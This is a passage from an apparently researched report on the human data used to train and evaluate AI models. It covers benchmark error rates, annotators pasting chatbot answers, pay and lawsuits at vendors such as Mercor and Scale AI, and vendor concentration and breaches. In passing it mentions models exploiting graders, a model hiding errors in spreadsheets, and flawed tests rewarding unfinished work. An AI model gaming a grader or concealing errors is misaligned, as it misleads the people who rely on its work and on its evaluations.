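|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 of 202 that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed | 86 | at least 43% |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | 60% |
| FrontierMath | all 350 | 147 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 that OpenAI's o3 often failed | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 that an automatic filter flagged | 249 | at least 34% |

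The auditors didn't all count the same things as errors. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or unphysical. They dropped another 11 during labelling, some because the questions were badly posed. The physicists treated a missing assumption as a fault. For example, one question about a magnetic material didn't state which of two conventions it used, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four.

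A common fault in the coding tests is a check that rejects correct programs. One SWE-bench Verified task fails any solution that doesn't contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the instructions. Three engineers had independently reviewed each candidate task before OpenAI released the test in 2024. The tasks come from real software projects, so this error is evidence about how well experts review tasks, not how well they write them.

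The way developers choose hard questions raises the error rate. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to show that leading models failed their questions, and a model is nearly always marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and models solve 90 percent of the sound ones. The finished test would contain all 50 faulty questions but only 95 sound ones, so the error rate would rise from 5 percent among submissions to 34 percent.

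For *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, seventeen experts reviewed the 20 questions that models found hardest, mixed with 20 that every model had answered correctly. They recommended keeping 15 of the easy questions unchanged, but only 4 of the hard ones.

Buyers of RL tasks also want tasks that the model rarely passes, so the same process can fill a training set with faulty tasks. The most harmful are those where one attempt in 64 happens to match a wrong reference answer, because training then strongly reinforces that attempt and treats the correct ones as failures. Requiring a pass rate of at least one in 64 therefore removes many impossible tasks but keeps some of the most harmful ones.

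Vendors' tasks may be better or worse than these tests. Their paying customers run models on the tasks and can refuse bad ones, but outside scientists can't examine them.

### Crowd workers, an expert and a model on one task

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared different sources of labels on the same task. Each had to decide whether German comments on political TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants or only critical of immigration policy.

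When the researchers first asked this as a single question, people barely agreed, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.175. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Six workers recruited through Prolific answered this version and reached between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar measure. The original question therefore probably caused much of what had looked like careless work.

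An expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers and agreed with the workers' majority on 88.3 percent of them (κ = 0.73). The expert's κ with individual workers averaged 0.65, while the workers' κ with one another was only 0.47. When the workers were unanimous, the expert agreed with them 96.3 percent of the time. Pairs of workers agreed only 56 to 69 percent of the time on contested topics, compared with over 90 percent on clear ones. Most of the disagreement looks honest, because accidental clicks would be spread more evenly across topics.

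Human labels cost 8.3 cents each, and labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. The researchers trained small classifiers on either 3,800 human labels or nearly 25,000 from GPT-5.2. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did considerably better at about a tenth of the total cost, but only when GPT-5.2 was also given the two separate questions. Other model-labelling setups flagged too many comments about border control and competition for jobs. This bias was systematic, so labelling more comments wouldn't have removed it.

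The researchers still used people's majority votes to decide which classifier was better. Recognizing hostility in a short comment also takes no professional training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could replace a tax lawyer. It does suggest that developers should try a model and a better question before paying for human labels on this kind of task.

### Annotators who use AI

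Many people who are paid for their judgments use chatbots while they work. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarize texts. Summarizing lends itself to AI use more than most tasks do, and the estimate relied on keystroke records and an automatic detector.

AI use by survey respondents seems to vary greatly by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025 and recorded respondents' keystrokes and pasting. They suspected 8 percent of Prolific respondents and 83.7 percent of Mechanical Turk respondents of using AI. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk respondents also had related internet addresses, so some people may have been running several accounts. Each group had only about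 50 people, and the researchers couldn't confirm who had used AI.

The best current measurement of AI use in online research comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions they had made since December 2022. The workers had used ChatGPT for only 1.0 percent of the submissions, and the share hadn't detectably risen in more than three years. But 68 percent of them had used it at least once, and the top 5 percent accounted for 64 percent of the AI-assisted submissions.

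Workers admit to much less AI use. In a separate survey, 11 percent of Prolific workers said they had ever used AI on a study, or 14 percent when the survey method hid individual answers. About 63 percent of those surveyed use ChatGPT every week. If 68 percent of these weekly users have used it on a study, at least 43 percent of all workers have. Some may have forgotten a single use, and the people who shared their histories may not be typical.

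The 1 percent figure could be too low for expert work. Sehgal and colleagues counted only ChatGPT use, and three quarters of the workers also used other AI services. They also found more AI use on longer and better-paid tasks, and vendors' tasks are usually much longer and better paid than an online survey. But vendors watch their contractors more closely. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that contractors must install time-tracking software and that the company had caught some using AI to rate AI outputs. Some expert contractors do therefore use AI this way, but Futurism gives no rate.

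The studies of crowd workers don't measure how often people at data vendors invent a medical degree or rent out an account. A few impostors who guess would do little harm to a large set of comparisons. If 10 percent of annotators choose at random, they flip 5 percent of the labels, and the developer needs about 1.2 times as much data to compensate. The damage is more concentrated in rubrics, because one impostor may be the only author of dozens of them.

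A good rubric pasted from a strong model may work just as well for training as one an expert wrote. But the buyer has paid an expert's rate for something it could have generated for a few cents, possibly with its own model. Pasting also makes quality checks misleading, because two annotators who consult the same model will agree and produce a high κ.

For oversight, the loss of independence matters more than the money. Suppose a model reviewing leases misses one dangerous clause in ten, and a lawyer working independently also misses one in ten. Together they miss one in a hundred. If the lawyer pastes in the same model's answers, together they miss one in ten, but the records still show that a person checked every lease.

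### Catching errors and fraud

Vendors can hide test items with known answers among the real ones. If an annotator must get at least eight out of ten yes-or-no items right, someone who guesses will pass about 5 percent of the time, and someone who is 90 percent accurate will pass 93 percent of the time. Hakimi and colleagues used a 50-item qualification test and kept six of their eight recruits. Testing annotators with known answers costs little for short judgments but a lot for work like the 18-hour spreadsheets in *FrontierFinance*. It also fails to catch annotators who paste in a chatbot's answers whenever the chatbot answers correctly, and Xu and Malkin note that models may pass ordinary attention checks better than people do.

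They found pasting a fairly reliable sign of AI use. Preventing AI use is harder than detecting it. They found no signs of it among 50 Prolific respondents they had asked not to use AI, compared with four people in the group they hadn't asked. That difference could easily be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that such measures can reduce AI use without ending it.

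Tracking individual workers across projects could achieve more, because a few workers account for most of the AI use. Without the 5 percent of workers who used AI most, the share of AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data would fall from 1.0 to 0.4 percent. A platform would still have to identify those workers in advance.

Paying for accuracy would give annotators a reason to be careful, but platforms often pay regardless. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions, almost the same share as for other work. Sixty submissions that broke an explicit ban on AI had a payment decision, and researchers paid for all of them. Suppose a contractor earns $90 for a task and saves $60 worth of time by pasting in an AI answer. If losing the fee is the only penalty, the vendor has to catch two thirds of such cases to make pasting unprofitable. Paying for accuracy also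 requires a trusted answer to compare with. If the vendor uses the majority's answer instead, it pays people to guess what others will say and penalizes an expert who is right when most are wrong.

Having a second expert solve the question without seeing the first answer is a stronger check. Suppose two experts each get 80 percent of yes-or-no questions right. When they agree, they are wrong about 6 percent of the time. That falls to about 0.6 percent if the answer is a number and each expert's mistakes are spread evenly over ten plausible wrong values. Both figures assume that the experts make mistakes independently, which isn't true if an ambiguous question misleads both.

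Requiring authors to write out their full solutions is cheaper. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a workshop where mathematicians wrote questions for AI models, required this, and in several cases the author found a mistake and corrected the answer.

Models can now do much of the work of finding errors. The corrections to FrontierMath began with an AI-assisted review. It flagged about a third of the problems before people checked them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. On SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents and a researcher who checked their reports judged 200 tasks broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken.

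The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers marked this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent. It is especially bad for an automatic review to miss these faults, because they make a model look better than it is and reward unfinished work in training.

A simpler method is to recheck every question on which a strong model's answer is marked wrong. The physicists did this with Humanity's Last Exam and found that the model was at fault in only 8 of the 98 questions. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, also used model results to choose questions for review. Experts rechecked 462 of its roughly 3,500 questions and corrected 112 of those, or 24 percent.

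Both methods saved experts from rereading everything, but they are most efficient in fields where the model is more accurate than the person who wrote the question. In the fields where developers most need experts, the model is less accurate than the writer, so most differences between their answers will be the model's mistakes.

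## Pay and working conditions of annotators and their effect on the data

Checks on finished work can catch errors, but some errors may arise because annotators, the people who write and judge the data, have too little time, get contradictory instructions or are afraid to ask for help. Annotators have complained of all three, and some have sued. Whether annotators are treated fairly also matters, regardless of any effect on the data.

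### One contractor's experience

Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026) first told the story of Katya, the former journalist who joined a Mercor project for an unnamed client. The Verge and New York Magazine published the report in English in March, and 凤凰网's article is a Chinese version of it. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers.

Katya had left journalism for content marketing, where AI then automated much of the work. She found Mercor through a recruiter's LinkedIn post, and an AI interviewer called Melvin questioned her about her résumé by webcam. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job. To accept, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

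She enjoyed the work, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced it was over. She had been counting on the money for an apartment deposit. The next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. On that project, managers gave half an hour's notice of new tasks, and contractors raced to claim them before they ran out. Her next project was much like the cancelled one, but she also had to find requests the model couldn't handle. She had no extra time for this and earned $8 an hour less.

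Much of this instability comes from the way developers buy data. Suppose a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders a batch of tasks. The vendor recruits chemists, delivers the batch and stops work while the developer trains on it and looks at the results. The developer may then ask for a slightly different kind of task. If the new tasks take longer, the vendor's quoted price no longer covers the hours, so the vendor cuts pay or demands faster work. The developer may also decide it wants only organic chemists, or switch vendors. A senior employee of one vendor told Dzieza that developers "want to keep us in the dark", so the vendor does the same to its contractors.

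Even a considerate vendor would therefore have to stop and start work. But vendors decide who bears the cost of these interruptions, and because they don't pay contractors between projects, they can keep thousands of people waiting at almost no cost to themselves.

Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, wrote in Longreads (2026) that she was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Its spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that the work is done on contract and can end at any time, and that many complaints come from people who expected something like a full-time job.

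Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke with about Mercor said demands rose and pay fell as projects went on. Some contractors do well, though, including a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. People with grievances are probably more willing to talk to reporters, so these interviews don't show how common bad treatment is.

### The cheaper end of the market

Vendors also hire thousands of people for work that needs no professional training. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that on November 11, 2025, Mercor told contractors that their project, Musen, was ending because of "project scope changes". It then offered them a project called Nova at $16 an hour instead of $21. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* identifies the customer as Meta.

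Lindsay, a graphic designer who had been tagging Instagram videos, told Dzieza that the new project, Nova, was exactly the same job. The new online workspace had no team leaders or help channel, and contractors could no longer message one another directly. The new rate, $16 an hour, was below the minimum wage in California and several other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at that rate.

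Workers in poorer countries earn far less. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama, an outsourcing company, had paid workers in Kenya between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for toxic text and paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said this fee also had to cover supervisors, benefits and infrastructure, and that workers could earn as much as $3.74 an hour. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70, or one every eight minutes or so.

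The Washington Post reported in August 2023 that Scale AI's Remotasks platform often paid workers in the Philippines late, less than they expected or not at all. Scale said that payment problems were rare.

### Lawsuits

Most of the American lawsuits turn on whether annotators are employees or independent contractors. Contractors generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by a law firm that represents workers, explains the test that California applies. A worker is an employee unless the company can prove all of the following:

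- The worker is free from the company's control.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

A data vendor would probably struggle to pass this test even if its contractor were a lawyer with a private practice. The lawyer has an independent business, but it sells legal advice, while the vendor sells rubrics and other training data.

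In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI contractor, sued the company in San Francisco. He alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when a task ran over its time estimate and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale denied the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, about five days of its 2024 revenue. The settlement, which has preliminary court approval, covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. Because the case never reached trial, no judge decided whether Scale's annotators were employees.

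According to Gazetteer SF, the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale in May 2025, on the same day that another former worker, Chloe Agape, sued the company for wage theft.

Surge AI faces similar claims. A suit filed on May 20, 2025 accuses the company of deliberately misclassifying annotators to gain a "major windfall in labor costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Clarkson Law Firm, which filed the suit, also says Surge failed to pay annotators for training time.

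By March 2026, workers had brought three class actions against Mercor over their employment status. At least seven more, over how Mercor collected and protected contractors' personal data, followed within weeks of a data breach at another company, according to Bindley (2026) in The Wall Street Journal. Another misclassification suit, White v. Mercor.io, reached a federal court in Texas on May 8. Mercor asked the judge to send it to arbitration, as Morse (2026) reported in June in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*. Arbitration is private, and the contracts that require it often bar group claims. Someone owed $400 has little reason to pursue the claim alone, so a company can benefit greatly from moving a case to arbitration.

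The most important Kenyan cases are about content moderation. Daniel Motaung, who had reviewed Facebook posts as a Sama employee, sued Sama and Facebook's owner Meta in 2022 over working conditions and his dismissal. More than 180 other moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases could go ahead. That December, The Guardian reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators.

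These moderators removed posts rather than training language models. But a ruling that Meta is responsible for conditions at its contractor could also expose AI developers to liability, because they buy most of their expert data through vendors.

### Time limits

Several contractors said their deadlines kept getting tighter. A retail expert who worked for Mercor had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. Someone who can't do the job properly in that time can hurry, work extra hours without pay, or use a chatbot. The retail expert turned off the time tracker and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a request the chatbots couldn't answer. Chris, a television producer, stopped the timer when a task ran over and finished it without pay.

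These responses affect the data differently. Hurrying causes errors, and using a chatbot removes the human judgment the customer paid for. Unpaid work may produce excellent data, because the worker still spends as long as the task needs, but it falsifies the vendor's records. If an eight-hour task is recorded as three and a half hours, managers may conclude that the target is reasonable and tighten it again. At Mercor's average rate of $90 an hour, the contractor would earn about $39 for each hour worked.

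In experiments, time limits have been less harmful than this testimony might suggest. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena and colleagues asked crowd workers whether documents were relevant to a search and compared their answers with those of trained assessors. Limiting the time improved the answers, which were best at 25 to 30 seconds per document. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna and colleagues made people label images and short texts so quickly that mistakes were inevitable. By combining several people's answers and accounting for their reaction times, they could often recover accurate labels about ten times as fast as with ordinary methods.

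Both experiments used judgments that take seconds, but fact-checking takes longer. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), citing The Guardian, describes a worker who rated answers from Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic. Her time limit for reading, checking and rating about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. If reading takes two minutes and the answer makes ten factual claims, she has 78 seconds to check each one. She can probably confirm the date of a battle, but not whether two drugs are safe together.

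According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024), the McKinney suit similarly alleges that Scale gave workers too little time to develop safeguards, including responses to questions about self-harm and violence. If that's true, developers may be getting rushed safety data on the subjects where they most need careful judgment. Scale settled without admitting the allegation.

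### Pay

Raising pay doesn't reliably make people more accurate. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, varied what Mechanical Turk workers earned for putting images in order and solving word puzzles. Better-paid workers completed more tasks but were no more accurate.

In the same study, how workers were paid mattered more. They produced better results for less money when they were paid only for completing a whole puzzle than when they were paid for each word. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses for accuracy helped only when they were large enough to notice and when more effort on the task led to better answers. Writing a rubric is probably such a task, since another hour spent looking for ways to cheat it can expose a bad criterion.

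These experiments provide little evidence about the most obvious effect of pay, which is on who takes the job. Mason and Watts compared people who were already on Mechanical Turk. A vendor that offered $16 an hour for contract law would attract few practicing attorneys, though those who accepted might be no less careful than before. The null result is better evidence about a cut from $21 to $16 for tagging videos, which nearly anyone can do. Katya suspected that Mercor was testing how little it could pay "without jeopardizing the data". If it was, the data could have stayed just as good.

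### Instructions, secrecy and fear

Hakimi and colleagues' experiment with TikTok comments is good evidence that unclear instructions damage data. The evidence that changing instructions partway through a project also damages data is only testimony, but the mechanism is simple. If half the leases in a training set are labeled under a rule that a certain clause is risky, and the other half under a later rule that it is safe, a model that can't tell which rule applied will learn to call the clause risky half the time. Contractors also complained that managers couldn't resolve contradictions. Chris said the reply to a request for guidance could be a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment."

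Vendors usually don't tell annotators who the customer is or what the work is for. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2013) tested a similar situation with Mechanical Turk workers who marked cells in medical images. Workers who were told that they were helping to identify tumor cells did more work than those given no explanation, but the quality was about the same. Quality fell among those told that their work would be thrown away. So withholding the purpose may do little harm, at least when the task is clear. An expert writing a rubric has more use for the information, because a pharmacist and a frightened parent need different answers about a drug.

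Fear of removal could make annotators either more careful or less careful. Ho and colleagues found signs that Mechanical Turk workers try harder because they expect buyers to reject poor work. But several Mercor contractors feared being removed for working slowly, which gave them a reason to submit a doubtful answer instead of investigating it. Some also had nobody to tell when a task was faulty. The only evidence that this fear affects expert data is testimony.

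Turnover probably does more harm when the work is difficult. If a newcomer needs three hours to learn a project's rules, training takes up 30 percent of a ten-hour stint but only 3 percent of a hundred-hour one. Annotators presumably also get better with practice at predicting how a model will exploit a grader. Confidentiality agreements stop them from describing their past projects, so a new vendor can't easily identify the experienced ones. No experiment has measured this loss.

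Some turnover is not caused by bad management. A linguist told Dzieza that by late 2025, models could answer almost any question he invented, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most. If his hours and pay rate stayed the same, each rubric cost at least three times as much. The project then ended, and he had been out of work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza.

Distress could also make annotators less accurate, but the evidence from Kenya concerns their health, not the quality of their labels. Someone who reads descriptions of abuse all day might become numb to milder cases and stop flagging them, or become more alert and flag too many. Vendors could look for either effect by giving annotators the same hidden test items early and late in a project.

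### Platform-work law

The European Union's Platform Work Directive gave member states until December 2, 2026 to write new protections into national law. It applies to online work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, if the platform uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. If the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs a worker, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. National law and court decisions determine what counts as control, so the same contractor could be an employee in one country and self-employed in another.

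Other protections also cover self-employed workers. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. The platform must also give workers a way to contact one another privately. A vendor that automatically removed someone in Lisbon for missing a time target, or ran a workspace like Nova's without any private channel, would have trouble complying.

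Members of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards, are also negotiating a global treaty on platform work. In June 2025 they decided that the rules should include a binding convention, and scheduled the final round of talks for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States has ratified very few, so American vendors would be among the last affected.

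Data vendors can also recruit elsewhere if one place tightens its rules, whereas an Uber driver has to be in the same city as the passengers, as Glenn Danas, a lawyer at Clarkson, points out. Moving the work is easy when the task is tagging videos but harder when it requires knowledge of American tax law.

### Fairness to workers

An adult who accepts $45 an hour for interesting work isn't obviously wronged if the work ends abruptly. Annotators have a stronger complaint when the vendor encourages them to arrange their lives around a project, then changes the pay or the deadline once they depend on it. Musen's contractors had heard that their project would last until the end of the year.

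Notice pay would cost little by industry standards. Lindsay estimated that about 5,000 other people worked on Musen. If they averaged 20 hours a week, one week's pay at the old rate would have cost $2.1 million. By the following summer, Mercor was paying its contractors about twice that amount every day. A developer or a large vendor can absorb the cost of a cancelled project far more easily than Katya can.

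Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, had a separate objection to the monitoring software, which she said took away "all the little bits that go into being a human", such as making coffee or stretching a sore back. That objection would remain even if the data improved. Whether Chris should have been working for free also doesn't depend on the quality of the data.

Experts also have reason to worry about selling the skills they live on. If one lawyer refuses to write rubrics, another probably will, so the first loses the fee and the model learns the skill anyway. Each lawyer has a reason to sell, even if all would do better by holding out for a higher price. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that people may need something like a union to own such data collectively and stop companies from playing sellers against one another. American contractors who agree on a price risk breaking antitrust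 law, while employees have a legal right to bargain together. The misclassification suits could therefore affect future pay as well as back pay.

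## Dependence on a few data vendors

A handful of large vendors connect experts with the developers who buy their judgment, so trouble at one vendor can affect several developers at once. This happened in June 2025, when Meta bought almost half of Scale AI and some of Scale's biggest customers left. It happened again in March 2026, when hackers downloaded data from Mercor.

### How concentrated the market is

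The table combines the revenue figures already given for Mercor and Handshake with figures from Contrary Research, a venture capital firm's research arm, and from Kourabi and Patel.

| Vendor | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | over $2 billion a year | June 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 |
| Handshake | nearly $1 billion a year | 2026 |
| Scale AI | $870 million to over $1.4 billion | 2024 |
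| Turing | about $300 million a year | early 2025 |
| Invisible Technologies | $134 million | 2024 |
| Micro1 | $100 million a year | December 2025 |

Some of these figures are both old and disputed. Contrary Research gives the lower figure for Scale, and the higher one is from Kourabi and Patel, who also put Surge at closer to $1 billion a year in January 2026.

If the whole market is worth $7 billion a year, as willdepue estimates, Mercor has about 29 percent of it, Surge 17 percent and Handshake 14 percent. Antitrust economists measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These three companies contribute about 1,330. Scale would add another 200 if it still sold $1 billion a year, and the small firms add very little. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so the data market is moderately concentrated.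 It is also easy to enter. Handshake became one of the largest vendors in about a year, and Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups selling RL environments. But a developer could still depend on a single vendor for one subject, such as radiology.

Vendors depend on their customers at least as much as their customers depend on them. Mercor gets about 91 percent of its revenue from makers of foundation models. According to 茄子, Mercor expects that share to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells more to startups and large companies, but that is a forecast for investors. Most environment startups have one to three customers, while Anthropic buys from more than a dozen of these startups. If Anthropic left a startup with three equal customers, the startup would lose a third of its revenue and Anthropic would lose perhaps a twelfth of its supply. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants enough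 competition to push prices down. Anthropic also makes most vendors build on specified software frameworks, which should make it easier to replace one vendor's environments with another's.

Some developers also hire experts themselves. OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic but uses fewer vendors. It is building an in-house team to rely on them less, and has a private platform, Feather, on which contractors work. xAI has recruited its own "AI tutors" since it started. Mercor recently kept $33 of every $100 in revenue as gross margin, so a developer saves money by hiring directly if it can recruit, manage and check experts for less than that. Neither OpenAI nor xAI has said what share of its expert work it does in-house.

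### When Scale lost its customers

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI lab. Google and OpenAI compete with Meta, and a developer's orders show a vendor what the developer is trying to teach its next model. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale because it worried that this kind of information would leak. OpenAI also cut ties with Scale. Scale denies sharing confidential information with Meta, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a competitor to Scale AI, raises funds at $500M valuation*.

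This is close to a natural experiment, because these customers left for reasons mostly unrelated to how much data they needed. If Scale's work had been hard to replace, losing it should have made their models worse.

Mercor, Surge and other vendors quickly took over the business, according to Contrary Research. Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $75 million in February 2025 to $450 million in October, and Micro1's rose from $7 million to $100 million over the year. Much of that growth might have happened without the deal, since both companies were small and growing fast, and Kourabi and Patel write that developers had already begun to favor vendors such as Surge.

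The customers' models were not visibly delayed. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. OpenAI had probably bought most of the data for GPT-5 before the deal, since the model came out so soon afterward. The later models are better evidence, especially OpenAI's. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI had built its flagship models on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for 18 months, so its progress came from post-training. A serious shortage of expert data should therefore have hurt OpenAI badly. But nobody outside these companies knows when the models would otherwise have appeared, so outsiders could not detect a delay of a few weeks.

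Developers can probably replace a large vendor within months, but this is weak evidence about whether they can replace the experts, because the same experts can move to another vendor. Annotators move easily. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, for example, worked on four platforms in three months. Although the Scale deal changed who sold expert data, it may hardly have changed how much of it developers could buy. A better test of scarcity would be an event that removed the experts themselves, such as a medical association forbidding its members to train AI.

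Even owning a large part of one vendor doesn't seem to free a lab from relying on others. By November 2025, Meta had owned 49 percent of Scale for five months, but Business Insider reported that Meta's Musen project at Mercor had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak.

The people who run data projects may be harder to replace than the experts. In February 2026, Mercor was offering Micro1's employees signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). At Mercor's average rate, an expert would have to work full time for more than ten years to earn $2 million. The offers fit what founders told Barber and Denain, that managing experts is harder than finding them. Mercor may also have wanted the employees' customer contacts or hoped to weaken a rival.

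Developers can evidently manage with less data for a while. Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, calls vendors important but "not absolutely crucial", because their customers have sometimes cut spending. But a developer can keep using tasks it has already bought, so temporary cuts don't rule out a long-run need for experts.

### The breach at Mercor

The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, free software that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. Fortune reported that a hacking group called TeamPCP hid code in it that stole login credentials (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The code was available for only a few hours, but stolen credentials keep working until someone cancels them. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of the company's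 systems between March 24 and 30 and downloaded data.

Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that included apparent Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. A complaint against Mercor, summarized in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, gives this breakdown, based on press reports:

- about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks, including recorded interviews and government documents
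- about 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data
- about 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, including Social Security numbers

If that is right, more than 70 percent of the stolen data was video and identity documents, which put the contractors at risk but are of little use for training a model. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) also lists screenshots of contractors' computers. These could matter to developers because they may show a customer's confidential task even when the task itself is stored elsewhere.

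A Meta spokesperson confirmed to The Wall Street Journal that the company had paused its work with Mercor, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), but neither is known to have stopped its projects.

Mercor told its experts in June that it had finished investigating the March data breach, and offered those affected two years of free credit monitoring. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Mercor concluded the breach exposed sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. One class action covers more than 40,000 people, which is under 1 percent of five million and so consistent with Mercor's description. Mercor also said the effect on customers' data was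 limited because many customers run projects on their own platforms. Meta nevertheless ended its work with the company. Mercor's sales kept growing, and its annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June, three months after the attack.

### Interruptions

A breach at a shared vendor can interrupt several developers at once. Each suspends its projects after learning that the intruder may have seen its instructions. The experts can't log in, so they look for other work while the vendor spends weeks finding out what was taken. The developers then all try to move their orders at the same time, so they compete for the remaining vendors' project managers and reviewers.

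The lost work may still be small. Suppose a vendor supplies 30 percent of a developer's new tasks and replacing it takes six weeks. The developer loses 0.3 × 6/52, or about 3.5 percent, of a year's new tasks. If expert data accounts for 5 percent of a well-balanced budget, as in the earlier example, this loss slows progress by less than 0.2 percent over the year, or less than a day. The harm would be much greater if the vendor had the only team able to teach a particular skill and the developer had to release its model without it.

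Using several vendors offers less protection if they all rely on the same software. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack on LiteLLM. A similar attack could disable a developer's main and backup vendors at the same time. Attackers could also corrupt the training data that a compromised vendor delivers.

### Leaks between rivals

Developers' instructions to vendors are valuable because they contain lessons that took a lot of work to learn. Suppose a developer spends months finding out that its model hides errors in spreadsheets. It then tells a vendor which tricks to look for and how many points to deduct for each. A rival that gets those guidelines learns what to fix and how to grade it without doing the research.

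The most direct way for a rival developer to get a vendor's data is to buy a stolen copy. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that data stolen from Mercor was allegedly on sale for $1 million, to as many buyers as wanted it. That is less than Mercor was then paying its contractors each day, which was more than $1.5 million. Kannegieter says it was unclear how much of the stolen data was training data. If it was mostly interview videos, a rival would have gained little.

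Information can also leak when people change jobs. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee had downloaded confidential documents about customer strategy before joining Mercor. Contractors also take knowledge from one project to the next. A lawyer who learns on one developer's project how to write a criterion that a model can't exploit will probably use that skill on another developer's project, even if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

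Some sharing between customers is part of a vendor's business. Foody writes that Mercor uses the same experts and evaluation methods for AI labs and ordinary companies, and adds, "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." Mercor can do this without passing on anyone's documents, but the first customer still pays for experience that benefits later customers.

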